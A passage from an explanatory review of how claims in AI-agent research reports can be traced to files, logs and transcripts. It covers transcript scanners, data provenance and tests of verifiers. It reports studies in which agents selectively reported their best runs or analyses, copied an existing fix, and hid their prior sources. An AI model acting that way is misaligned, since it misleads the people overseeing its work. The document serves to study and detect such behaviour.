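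Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because the checker found about half of the labelled traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined. Traceability can't explain the whole gap, because unless many of the approvals were wrong, the checker must have found at least about 70% of GPT-6 Astra's traceable numbers, roughly twice the usual rate. Some of the gap probably comes from clearer labels and simpler sentences. GPT-6 Astra's average is also based on only four papers, which contain 113 numbers in total.

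The checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, even though 99% of the values occurred somewhere in the files. Yet the official judge rated these papers' integrity almost as highly as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers. The judge answered only two or three questions about traceability per paper, so it may have checked mainly headline results that were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable and others were not in any file. They treat this explanation for the mismatch as a hypothesis, because confirming it would require a labelled sample of Claude Opus 5.5's papers.

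### Running the code again

A program can also run the experiment again and compare the results. Repeating the five runs with the warm-up would show that the mean in S3 is wrong, because their accuracies would average about 91.2%. But a number can be reproducible even when the code that produced it doesn't do what the paper describes.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond the Text* using ReAgent, a system that reads a project's code and then tries to run it. They started with 188 projects by an automated research system called AutoSOTA and set aside 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was missing. Of the remaining 96, people found that 33 reproduced their reported results. Eight of those 33 still had a mismatch between the code and the report, or another flaw such as test answers leaking into training. In one project, the report credited an improvement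 to one way of adding data features, but the evaluation code used a different technique.

ReAgent read the code and flagged seven of those eight projects, which a rerun alone would have passed. It also raised many false alarms. Its published scores imply that it flagged 39 of the 96 projects and that 16 of those 39 had no problem.

A failed rerun doesn't prove that the reported number is false. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got only 30.66. It could run only the evaluation, because the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. ReAgent therefore recorded the rerun as "blocked" instead of counting the number as wrong.

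## How are statements about long logs tied to the lines behind them?

A rerun can't confirm S6, the claim that one run crashed and resumed from step 4,000, because the crash may never happen again. The evidence is in the log that the program wrote at the time. Suppose it was run 9. Without its warnings and most of its progress lines, the log might look like this:

```
    1  run 9, seed 4, commit 7be2
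  ...
  413  step 4,000, error 0.31
  414  saved state at step 4,000
  415  step 4,100, error 0.30
  416  step 4,200, error 0.30
  417  error: graphics card not responding
  418  process ended, exit code 1
  419  run 9, seed 4, commit 7be2
  420  restored from step 4,000
  421  step 4,100, error 0.30
  ...
 1063  finished at step 10,000
```

No single line establishes S6. Line 417 records an error, but programs often recover from errors, so the reader also needs line 418, which shows that the process ended. Line 420 gives the step, but on its own it would also fit a run that somebody had paused on purpose. Line 421 shows that training continued, and line 419 ties the restart to run 9. A good link for S6 would therefore cover lines 416 to 421 in a saved copy of the log. (The word "one" in S6 also depends on the other nine logs.)

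The log is easy to misread because lines 415 and 421 contain the same words, although the crash came between them. Someone who sees only line 420 might also conclude that the run crashed at step 4,000, when it had reached at least step 4,200.

Agents' transcripts are harder to search because they are longer and consist largely of free text. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that evaluating an agent can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per task. The meaning of a message can also depend on messages far from it. If an agent refuses a task in message 3 but carries on with it in message 7, an accurate quotation from message 3 doesn't show that the agent refused for good.

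### From a numbered message to a checked quotation

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls any automated method of finding patterns in such records a scanner. The simplest scanners only match text. Meridian Labs, which develops the open-source scanning library Inspect Scout, provides one that searches for "command not found" errors and returns a reference to each message that contains one. A search for "restored from" would work equally well for S6, because a program prints the same words every time.

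Agents phrase things less predictably. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals, but missed some that used other words. The scanner for statements like these is usually a language model, and the software around it has to link the model's findings to the text.

**Numbering.** The software first gives each message an identifier. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, the model in Inspect Scout sees short labels such as M1 and M2, and a program converts the labels in its answer into references to the original messages. If the model cites M900 in a transcript of 200 messages, no message will match. But if the agent printed the whole log of run 9 with a single command, all 1,063 lines would share one identifier, so a link for S6 would also need line numbers.

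A transcript may be too long for a model to read at once. Inspect Scout splits it into segments that each fill at most 80% of that limit, scans each one separately with the same question, and combines the answers. A common rule is to answer yes if the answer for any segment is yes. This can fail when related events fall into different segments. If a run crashes in one segment and resumes in the next, a model asked whether the run crashed and then resumed could reasonably answer no for both, and the combined answer would be wrong. It is safer to ask about crashes and restarts separately and have a program pair them in order.

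A model that scans a transcript can be required to cite the messages behind each finding. Dubois and colleagues recommend this because scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript. In their experience, requiring citations reduces these errors and makes the remaining ones easier for people to check, but they don't measure the effect. Citations don't help when the model overlooks an event.

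Converting M69 into a reference shows only that message 69 exists. If the model must also quote the message exactly, a program can search for the quoted words and reject any quotation the model invented or altered. The program should search only the cited message or line, because the words of line 421 would also match line 415. It should also show who wrote the message, since an agent's remark that "the run resumed" is just another claim.

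An exact comparison can also reject good findings. Mohl and colleagues print one finding in which the field name `file_path` appears as `filepath`, probably because of a formatting error. A program could ignore spaces and punctuation, but then it might miss a lost minus sign or decimal point. It seems better to send near matches to a person.

The viewer in Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout shows the model's explanation next to its references, and clicking an identifier opens the cited message. The reader can then judge whether the message supports the finding, which none of the automatic checks can establish.

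Mohl and colleagues give several examples of real passages that a model misread. They used scanners to look for flaws in benchmarks, the standard tests for AI agents. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, GPT-5.4 often reported missing software as a fault in the test, although installing the software is part of the task. In Tau2-Bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, GPT-5.4 mistook the customer's messages for leaked information. Both kinds of finding would pass a quotation check, because the software was missing and the customer had written the messages.

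A finding may also need to cite several passages. One agent had to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The scanner cited message 69, where the agent opened the official fix in the project's history, and message 86, where it made essentially the same change, down to the explanatory comment. Together the two messages are strong evidence that the agent copied the fix, which neither would be alone. The human reviewer gave the flaw the highest severity grade.

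### Three working tools

Inspect Scout, Docent and Transect all link findings to transcripts, but they keep different records and suit different questions.

| Tool | What it stores | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect Scout | The answer, an explanation and references to the cited messages | The explanation, with identifiers that open the messages |
| Docent | The queries, the prompts and each result, with citations if required | Tables of results, and a report that cites the runs behind each claim |
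| Transect | Recorded events, each label, the individual votes and the model responses behind them | A timeline of the run, with labels and events that open their source |

Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* includes an example of an Inspect Scout result for a conversation in which a chatbot declines to help someone break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The stored result contains the value "True", the answer "yes", a two-sentence explanation that mentions message M2, and that message's permanent identifier.

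Docent, made by the research lab Transluce, is designed for questions about many runs at once. A coding agent writes an analysis plan. In the plan, database queries select transcripts and a language model reads them. The plan can also select part of a transcript, such as the three messages before and after the first error. The messages keep their original positions, so a citation still leads to the right place in the full transcript (Transluce's *Reading Steps*). For S6, a window that small might include the crash but miss the restart, especially if the agent spent a while looking for the cause.

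Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains that each step in a Docent plan can cite the items it received directly, but not the items that earlier steps cited. Suppose one step summarises ten transcripts and the next concludes from the summaries that most crashes came from faulty graphics cards. That conclusion can cite the summaries, but not the error messages in the transcripts. To find those messages, the reader has to follow the plan back to the transcripts. If a summary left out a crash, the reader can't tell from the final step.

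The wording of the question also affects the answer. Transluce's *Best Practices* warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. Transluce suggests having the model assess each transcript separately and comparing the results afterwards.

The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built Transect on top of Inspect Scout to help people understand a single very long run. Some of its scanners copy recorded events, such as messages from a human operator, without using a language model. Others use one to label what the agent was doing. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the tool on an agent that wrote a machine-learning paper. The run produced about 13 million tokens. The main agent delegated much of the work to other agents and had 580 outputs.

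Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of those outputs five times. All five labels agreed for 474 outputs, or 81.7%. Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising", which suggests that the agent spent little effort on new ideas. A reader can open both. But each output could have only one main label, so the count may miss ideas that came up during other work. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement shows the labels are repeatable, not that they are correct. They had no human labels for comparison.

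A link in Transect can also open more text than the model read. By default, the built-in scanner that divides a run into phases receives excerpts of at most 300 characters from each message, and some outputs get their label from neighbouring ones without the model reading them. The stored tables identify these outputs. In the demonstration, however, a custom scanner gave the model the full text of all 580 outputs.

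### How well scanners agree with people

Transcript scanners have done very well in one comparison with human labels and much worse in another. The good result comes from Dubois and colleagues, whose April 2026 guidance draws on practice at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. The guidance recommends reading some transcripts by hand before building a scanner, then testing the scanner on human-labelled examples. These should include transcripts the scanner did not flag, to check for cases it missed.

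Dubois and colleagues' worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that the agents attempted ten times each. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that agents had sometimes declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then wrote a scanner with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and outright refusal. They gave the model whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

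On 400 labelled samples, the scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and it chose the correct one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because a single researcher supplied the labels, and the description lists GPT-5 as the scanning model but attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4. The size of the dataset is also unclear. The setup produced 400 transcripts and the database held 1,247, but the labelled set was supposedly 25% of the data, which would make the total 1,600.

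After the test, Dubois and colleagues also added calling a challenge unsolvable to the scanner's definition of indirect refusal, because some agents had given up this way. They compared the revised scanner with the same labelled set, so its performance on new transcripts is unknown.

Mohl and colleagues ran a more demanding test in July 2026. Their scanners looked for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks: answers the agent could find without doing the task, broken tools, unclear answer formats, and easily guessed answers. They developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, with some artificial flaws added, then froze them and tested them on another set without artificial flaws.

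Five people graded the severity of four kinds of flaw from 0 to 3, giving 742 grades in total. A grade of 2 or more counted as a flaw. Because flaws were rare, the reviewers looked at a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others, and the figures below are adjusted for this.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: precision / recall / F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers available | 0.39 / 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.42 / 0.50 |
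| Broken tools | 0.16 / 0.74 / 0.27 | 0.12 / 0.17 / 0.14 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.37 / 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.45 / 0.37 |
| Easy to guess | 0.62 / 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.44 / 0.54 |

About five in six of GPT-5.4's reports of broken tools were wrong by the reviewers' standard. Failed commands are common in transcripts, and whether one is a flaw depends on what the benchmark's designers intended, which the transcript often doesn't show. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need that information.

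The human grades are also uncertain. The reviewers could see the scanners' findings while grading the test set, which may have biased them towards the same conclusions and inflated the scores. They also reasonably disagreed about what counted as a flaw. In one case, an agent used a secret key it apparently remembered from its training. Both scanners quoted the line, but neither they nor the reviewer settled whether using the key was unfair.

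The scanners had low precision but were still useful for finding places to look. They found confirmed problems in widely used benchmarks, including some that a random manual check would probably have missed. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off the resulting chart. It found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs. The scanner cited the messages where the agent opened that file, so a reviewer could confirm the problem quickly.

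S6 is probably closer to the refusal example, because a crash and a restart leave explicit lines in the log, with little room for disagreement about their meaning. But neither study tested scanners on training logs, and both scored only the verdict on a whole transcript. A scanner that correctly reported a crash but cited the wrong lines would still have been scored as correct. To test the links, people would have to mark the lines that a correct finding should cite, such as lines 416 to 421 for S6, and count how often the scanner cites them.

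## What is the source of a claim that no single file states?

S6 can be linked to lines in a log. But no file contains the two means in S3 unless the agent saved them, the claim that the warm-up caused the gain (S4) appears in no record, and S5 is about changes that never happened. The source of claims like S3, S4 and S5 is a set of records plus what somebody did with them (arithmetic, an argument or a search). A link that covers only the records can open correctly and show real data even when the claim is misleading.

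### Where a calculated number comes from

Database researchers have a theory for this problem, because the answer to a database query often combines many rows from several tables. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. A value's where-provenance is the location from which the query extracted it, and its why-provenance is the source data that influenced its presence in the answer.

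Suppose the project keeps its accuracies in one table and its settings in another, and a query lists the accuracy of every run that used the warm-up. The where-provenance of run 7's accuracy, 91.4, is a single cell in the accuracy table. Its why-provenance also includes the row in the settings table that records that run 7 used the warm-up, because 91.4 would not be on the list without that row.

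The mean of 91.2 has no where-provenance, because a program calculated it instead of copying it. Its why-provenance includes the rows of all five runs, but a list of rows doesn't show which calculation the program used, and the median of the same rows is 91.1.

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) replaced the list with a formula. Each row gets a tag. The formula for a result multiplies the tags of rows that the query must combine to produce it, and adds the tags of rows that would each be enough alone. (A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic.) *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) discusses such formulas as how-provenance.

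For example, the accuracy of run 7 might be in both its result file (*a*) and the last line of its log (*b*), while a settings file (*c*) records the warm-up. The statement that a run with the warm-up reached 91.4% then has the provenance (*a* + *b*) × *c*. A reader can replace each letter with 1 if the file exists and 0 if it is missing. Without the result file, the formula gives (0 + 1) × 1 = 1, so the statement still has support. Without the settings file, it gives (1 + 1) × 0 = 0, so the statement has no support. With all three files, it gives 2, the number of separate ways to derive the statement. Green and colleagues showed that why-provenance and the calculations for several special kinds of database, such as those with uncertain rows, are cases of the same scheme.

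Averages need more than this, because removing a run changes the mean itself as well as its support. A system that tagged only finished results would need a separate result for every combination of runs that might remain, which is 31 for five runs and more than a million for twenty. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, showed that tagging rows alone can't meet all their requirements, one of which was to keep the record reasonably small. Their solution was to put the tags inside the calculation. If the runs with the warm-up have the numbers 6 to 10, the second mean in S3 looks like this, where ⊗ attaches a tag to a value:

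```
        r6⊗90.8 + r7⊗91.4 + r8⊗91.0 + r9⊗91.1 + r10⊗91.7
mean = --------------------------------------------------
               r6⊗1 + r7⊗1 + r8⊗1 + r9⊗1 + r10⊗1
```

With every tag set to 1, the mean is 456.0 / 5 = 91.2. Setting `r10` to 0 leaves out the best run and gives a mean of 364.3 / 4 ≈ 91.1. The gain over the runs without the warm-up shrinks only from 1.1 points to about 1.0, so S3 doesn't depend on one lucky run.

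The word "rose" adds a comparison between two means. This comparison is very robust here because the worst run with the warm-up beat the best run without it, so deleting runs can't reverse it as long as each set keeps at least one. The claim "The mean with the warm-up is above 91%" is more fragile. It still holds without run 10, but without runs 7 and 10 the mean is 90.97%.

Database programmers write such a condition on an aggregate as a HAVING clause. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) presents the first complete implementation of provenance for these conditions, fifteen years after Amsterdamer and colleagues worked on the theory. It also warns that two ways of writing the same query can have different provenance when the provenance records more than yes or no. A link for an aggregate should therefore store the query as the agent wrote it.

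Agents usually calculate averages in short scripts, so someone would have to build software that saves the tagged formula. The placeholders of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, such as `{mean(before.accuracy)}`, seem a good place to start because the program that fills in the number already has the inputs and the operation.

### Finding all the inputs afterwards

If nobody saved the formula, a language model can try to find the inputs. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about single tables. For about 1,500 answers, people marked the cells that support each phrase, including cells whose values don't appear in the answer. For example, if the answer is that an event lasted "50 seconds", the evidence is its start and end times.

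Their program, TraceBack, discards irrelevant rows and columns, splits the question into smaller ones, and finds the cells for each. The table gives its precision and recall for individual cells, in percent, on three collections:

| Method | ToTTo (Wikipedia) | FetaQA (Wikipedia) | AITQA (airline reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a few examples | 14.5 / 10.1 | 27.4 / 17.8 | 2.2 / 4.3 |
| TraceBack without splitting questions | 56.0 / 56.3 | 65.4 / 68.3 | 47.2 / 91.8 |
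| TraceBack | 74.2 / 67.1 | 89.8 / 78.8 | 52.4 / 95.2 |

All three rows come from GPT-4o, an old model, so current models would probably do better. Splitting the question helped on every collection, but precision on the airline reports rose to 86.3% when the researchers skipped the step that discards rows and columns.

For S3, recall matters more than these scores suggest, because leaving out one of the ten accuracies gives a different mean. If a program found each cell with a probability of 78.8%, independently of the others, it would find all ten only about 9% of the time. But the ten cells have the same label, so a program would probably find most of them or miss most of them. Anvekar and colleagues leave aggregation to future work.

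Evidence is harder to find when it is spread across several documents. In *CiteVQA* (2026), which tests whether models can answer questions about documents and point to the evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9% of the right evidence when it was in a single document and 55.3% when it was in several. Answer accuracy changed much less between the two settings, so a correct answer is a poor sign that the cited sources are complete.

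Models also tend to place citations badly when they cite several sources. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that 89 of 600 model outputs cited more than one source, and 71 of those 89 put all the citations at the end. If S3 ended with ten links, the reader would have to work out which five belong to which mean.

### When the agent chose the runs

Suppose the agent trained with the warm-up eight times but reported only the best five runs. The other three scored 89.5%, 89.9% and 90.2%. The mean of all eight is 90.7%, so the real gain is 0.6 points instead of 1.1. All five links still work and the tagged sum is still correct, but the sum leaves out the other three runs.

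The choice also makes luck a more plausible explanation. If the warm-up made no difference, all five runs with it would beat all five runs without it 1 time in 252, because there are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten. An agent that can choose the best five of eight warm-up runs would get this result about 1 time in 23, because the top five of all thirteen runs would have the warm-up in 56 of 1,287 cases. A reader who sees files for only ten of the runs would calculate 1 in 252.

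The source of S3 therefore has to include the rule for choosing runs and the full list of runs it applies to:

```
claim     Mean accuracy with the warm-up was 91.2%.
rule      all runs with the warm-up, seeds 1 to 5
fixed     before the first run, in commit 41d0
all runs  list from the job scheduler, hash e7b4
used      runs 6, 7, 8, 9, 10
left out  none
formula   mean(accuracy)
```

The list of runs should come from the software that starts the jobs, because an agent that hides a run could also leave it off its own list. Auditors test separately whether such a list is complete. The rule for choosing runs should be dated before the agent sees the results, because afterward it can usually come up with a reasonable-sounding rule that keeps the favorable runs.

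This happened in InnovationEval, the test by Owen and Bye in which two models repeated near-identical training runs. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors, and the target was the improvement from SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the models submitted the best result for each dataset.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model being trained). Links from the write-ups to the winning result files would not have revealed the problem.

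On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. That fell to 15% when Owen and Bye counted only the improvement within the task's scope and accounted for the method's slower training, so selection explains only some of the drop. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Two models on one task can't show how common this is.

### Running the agent again to measure its choices

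An agent can select which analysis to report, as well as which runs. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test fixed in advance would produce a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. Because the agents were encouraged to look for something striking, the rates would probably be lower for a narrow question.

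An agent can report a misleading p-value without being dishonest. For example, an agent studying a minimum wage might look at teenagers and adults, see a larger effect on teenagers, and report only that effect. It may describe the analysis accurately and calculate the p-value correctly, but the p-value is valid only if somebody chose teenagers before looking at the results.

With a human researcher, nobody can replay the choice. An agent can start again from the same prompt on different data, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much the results drove the selection. They run the agent's final code on many random parts of the data, sort those parts by how favourable the p-value looks, and let the agent redo the whole task on them. Then they calculate:

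```
     how often the agent picks this analysis on favourable parts
λ = -------------------------------------------------------------
           how often the agent picks this analysis overall
```

If the agent picks the analysis on 60% of the favourable parts but 30% overall, λ is 2. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one, so 0.03 becomes 0.06 and the result is no longer significant at the usual level. In simulations, the correction lowered the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

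Gunsilius and colleagues also tried the method on data from published studies. On minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it did not select results is therefore weak evidence.

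The agents' corrections for trying several analyses didn't solve the problem either, because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data. The replay method needs a prompt that nobody revised after seeing results, an agent whose selection habits are stable, and enough money to run it many times. For an expensive training experiment like the classifier's, keeping a complete list of runs is much cheaper than replaying the experiment.

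### What supports a claim about a cause

S4 says that the warm-up caused the gain. Its evidence includes everything behind S3, but a reader also needs to know how to get from the numbers to the cause. Writing out the argument makes the missing pieces visible:

| Part of the argument | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Mean accuracy was 90.1% in the runs without the warm-up and 91.2% in the runs with it. | Ten result files, the formula and the rule for choosing runs |
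| Luck | Luck with the seeds is unlikely to explain the difference. | The same files and a calculation, such as the 1 in 252 |
| Nothing else changed | The two sets of runs differed only in the warm-up. | The full diff, settings, data and software versions |
| Linking assumption | If only one thing differed and luck doesn't explain the result, that thing caused it. | None |

If the same diff also doubled the length of training, only the third statement, that nothing else changed, is false. It is also the one an agent is most likely to leave out, because no file records it.

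More runs can repair the argument. The agent needs to train with each change alone, which might give these means:

| | Original length | Doubled length |
|---|---|---|
| Without warm-up | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| With warm-up | 90.2% | 91.2% |

S3 compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. The other two cells show that the warm-up adds only 0.1 points at either training length and that longer training accounts for nearly all the gain. If those two cells were both 90.1%, neither change would help alone, and at most half of S4 would be correct.

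It seems best to give the reader both the premises and the reasoning under S4, but in different forms. Each premise should link to an artifact, and the report should print the linking assumption as a sentence the reader can reject. ScientistOne sets a similar standard for conclusions. With links to the premises alone, the reader gets ten result files and a diff but no explanation of how they add up to a cause. The reader may then supply a sensible argument that the agent never made, and may not notice that a premise is missing. A link to the agent's reasoning alone leads only to more of the agent's own text, which can be fluent and wrong.

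Agents' claims about causes deserve this scrutiny. In InnovationEval, both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that had little effect. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, presented one change as its main novelty, but that change contributed little to its score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict.

In Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The authors gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World, and the complaints included unsupported conclusions. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Two papers are only an anecdote, but larger tests also find conclusions difficult. SciConBench, which has agents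 draw scientific conclusions from sources on the web and compares them with conclusions by experts, reports a factual F1 of only 0.337 for the best agent in its first paper. (Kosmos, too, was less accurate when it combined findings than when it reported a single analysis.)

### Whether a verifier notices missing evidence

The tagged formula's result changes automatically when a run disappears. A language model that checks S4 should likewise withdraw its approval if someone removes the settings files. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 300 claims, in which the researchers replaced all the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and 32 of those verdicts were "refuted". Only 27 of the 43 matched the known answer.

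Requiring a quotation helped less than expected. Another version of the system counted a verdict only if it came with a quotation that an auditing model accepted. It still decided 38 claims, or 25 with a larger auditing model, and all of those verdicts relied on passages about something else.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) proposes training the verifier on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, and requiring it to answer "not enough information" the second time. Missing evidence is easier to detect when all of it is gone than in S4, where nine-tenths may be present and only the settings missing. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that a verifier can't detect a missing step if it scores each passage separately. The test for S4 should therefore remove one premise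 at a time and show the verifier all the others together.

### What supports a claim that nothing happened

The third premise of S4 is a negative claim, and S5 is part of it. S5 amounts to saying that the number of changes to evaluation code is zero. Written as a tagged sum, that count has no terms, so there is no row to link to. What the agent can record is where it looked, how it looked and what came back:

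```
claim    None of the four commits after 0e5b changed
         evaluation code.
scope    everything in the folder eval/
search   git log --name-only 0e5b..7be2
result   train.py
```

The search lists the files that each commit changed, and none are in `eval/`. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss a change to the evaluation code that the agent made before running the experiments and then reversed. Even the full list of commits misses an edit that the agent never committed.

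An empty result can also come from a bad search. If the agent misspells `evaluate.py` as `evalute.py` when searching the Git history, Git can return an empty list without an error, just as it would for a file that nobody changed. The agent can check for this by running the same search on an older part of the history in which the evaluation code did change, and include that result in the record.

The scope causes more trouble. The list of changed files might also contain `settings.yaml`, which lists the test pictures for the evaluation program. That file isn't in `eval/`, so the check passes even if the agent removed the fifty hardest pictures. Or the agent might install a new version of the library that loads the pictures, which could change the accuracy without changing any file in the project. In both cases the search works and the statement about `eval/` is true, but S5, as a reader understands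 it, is false.

Replacing the negative claim with a positive one is often safer. For every run, the software around the agent can save a single hash covering the evaluation code, its settings, the test pictures and the versions of the installed libraries. If all ten hashes match, all ten runs used the same evaluation as far as those items go. This also fills a gap in the evidence for S3 by showing that both means measured the same thing. The hash can't cover things that nobody thought to include, such as the graphics card driver.

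A claim of novelty is also a negative claim, since it means nobody has published the method before. No search covers everything ever published, but one counterexample refutes the claim, and it may be in the transcript. In InnovationEval, the models barely acknowledged existing work even where their reasoning showed that their methods came from it. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built on a partial version of the technique, but its write-up didn't mention it.

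### Asking why something is missing

Database researchers have also studied missing answers. *Why Not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) describes how to find the step that discarded an item the user expected in a query result. If a reader wonders why run 12 isn't part of the mean, such a trace could lead to a line in the script that keeps only the five best runs. If the reader expected `settings.yaml` among the evaluation files, it could lead to the filter that admits only the folder `eval/`.

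Answering a "why-not" question differs from proving absence, because the question concerns one named item and the data and the query are taken as given. To prove S5, the agent has to rule out every change in the scope, including ones nobody thought of, and show that the searched records were complete. Why-not questions are still a good way to test a negative claim, because checking a few well-chosen suspects can reveal that the scope was too narrow.

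Glavic, Köhler and colleagues note in *Towards Constraint-based Explanations for Answers and Non-Answers* that, for databases of realistic size, answers to such questions may be too long to help a user. They suggest logical constraints as a shorter explanation. For S5, a constraint could be that the agent's account had no permission to write to `eval/`. That rule, with a record that it was in force throughout, would cover every file in the folder as well as uncommitted edits.

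### How well models handle absence

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for answering "no" when a search finds nothing. The evidence must be complete for the area it covers, and that area must include everything the question asks about. In the paper's example, somebody asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If a full index of the conference doesn't contain the phrase, "no" is justified. Not finding it in the top twenty results of a keyword search, or in a full index of the main track alone, isn't enough. The agent that checked only its last commit for S5 made the same mistake as somebody who relies on the main-track index.

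They built 2,500 pairs of examples with the same question and the same listed facts, changing only what the evidence covered. In one member of each pair "no" was justified, and in the other the right answer was "unknown". The table shows how often three small models wrongly answered "no", followed by how often they wrongly answered "unknown":

| Model | Plain question | Rule stated, with step-by-step reasoning |
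|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% / 21.6% | 27.9% / 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% / 11.8% | 12.4% / 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% / 0.9% | 24.8% / 4.9% |

Larger models may do better, but people are likely to use small ones to check thousands of claims cheaply. The hardest cases were those where only the type of source implied that the evidence was incomplete. Under the main prompts, the models recognised at most 27.9% of these. The problem also appeared with real documents. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right answer for 98.1% of indexes that were complete but too narrow, but only 27.8% of incomplete lists of titles.

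The models did much better when the coverage was stated outright. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they then judged both members correctly in 94.9% to 100% of the pairs that contrasted complete with partial evidence. An agent that reports S5 should therefore write "all four commits, all files" next to its search result, even if the command already implies it.

Some verifiers would reject S5 anyway. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) requires the model to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention something. Without that rule, a model tends to treat a missing mention as a contradiction and marks too many claims as false. The rule suits web pages, which rarely cover a subject completely. But Git's list of changed files covers every commit in its range, and a verifier applying the rule to that list would have to mark even a well-documented S5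 as insufficient.

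## How often do the sources that AI systems cite support their claims?

The agent could support S5 with a full list of its commits, but it might just as easily link to the diff of the last commit. Most measurements of how often AI systems pick the right source come from systems that cite web pages. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) report in *Cited but Not Verified* that leading models' links nearly always open and usually lead to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations, depending on the model, support the facts in the sentence. The evidence on links to code, logs and data is much less direct.

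### Precision and recall for one short answer

Suppose a user asks an AI search engine about a bridge, and the answer has four sentences and five citations. (The bridge and the pages are invented.)

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A | The opening year | Yes |
| It is 420 metres long and carries trams. | B and C | B has the length, C mentions the trams | Yes, by both together |
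| It closed for repairs in 2019. | B and D | B has nothing about repairs, D is about another bridge | No |
| It is the oldest bridge in the city. | None | – | No |

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined two scores for such answers in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of sentences about the world that their citations fully support, here 2/4 = 50%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. The citation of page A counts, as do those of pages B and C in the second sentence, so precision is 3/5 = 60%.

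B and C count because together they support the whole sentence, and neither does so alone. If C had also given the length, B would have added nothing, and precision would have been 2/5 = 40%. Recall would have stayed the same.

Unlike ordinary recall, citation recall counts sentences instead of links. As with links between prose and code, a system could raise its recall by citing everything, but its precision would fall sharply. Neither score measures truth, so both would stay the same if page A had the wrong year.

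### The search engines of 2023

Liu and colleagues asked each of four AI search engines 1,450 questions in early 2023. The questions included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators applied the "according to" test to the answers and rated how useful each answer seemed.

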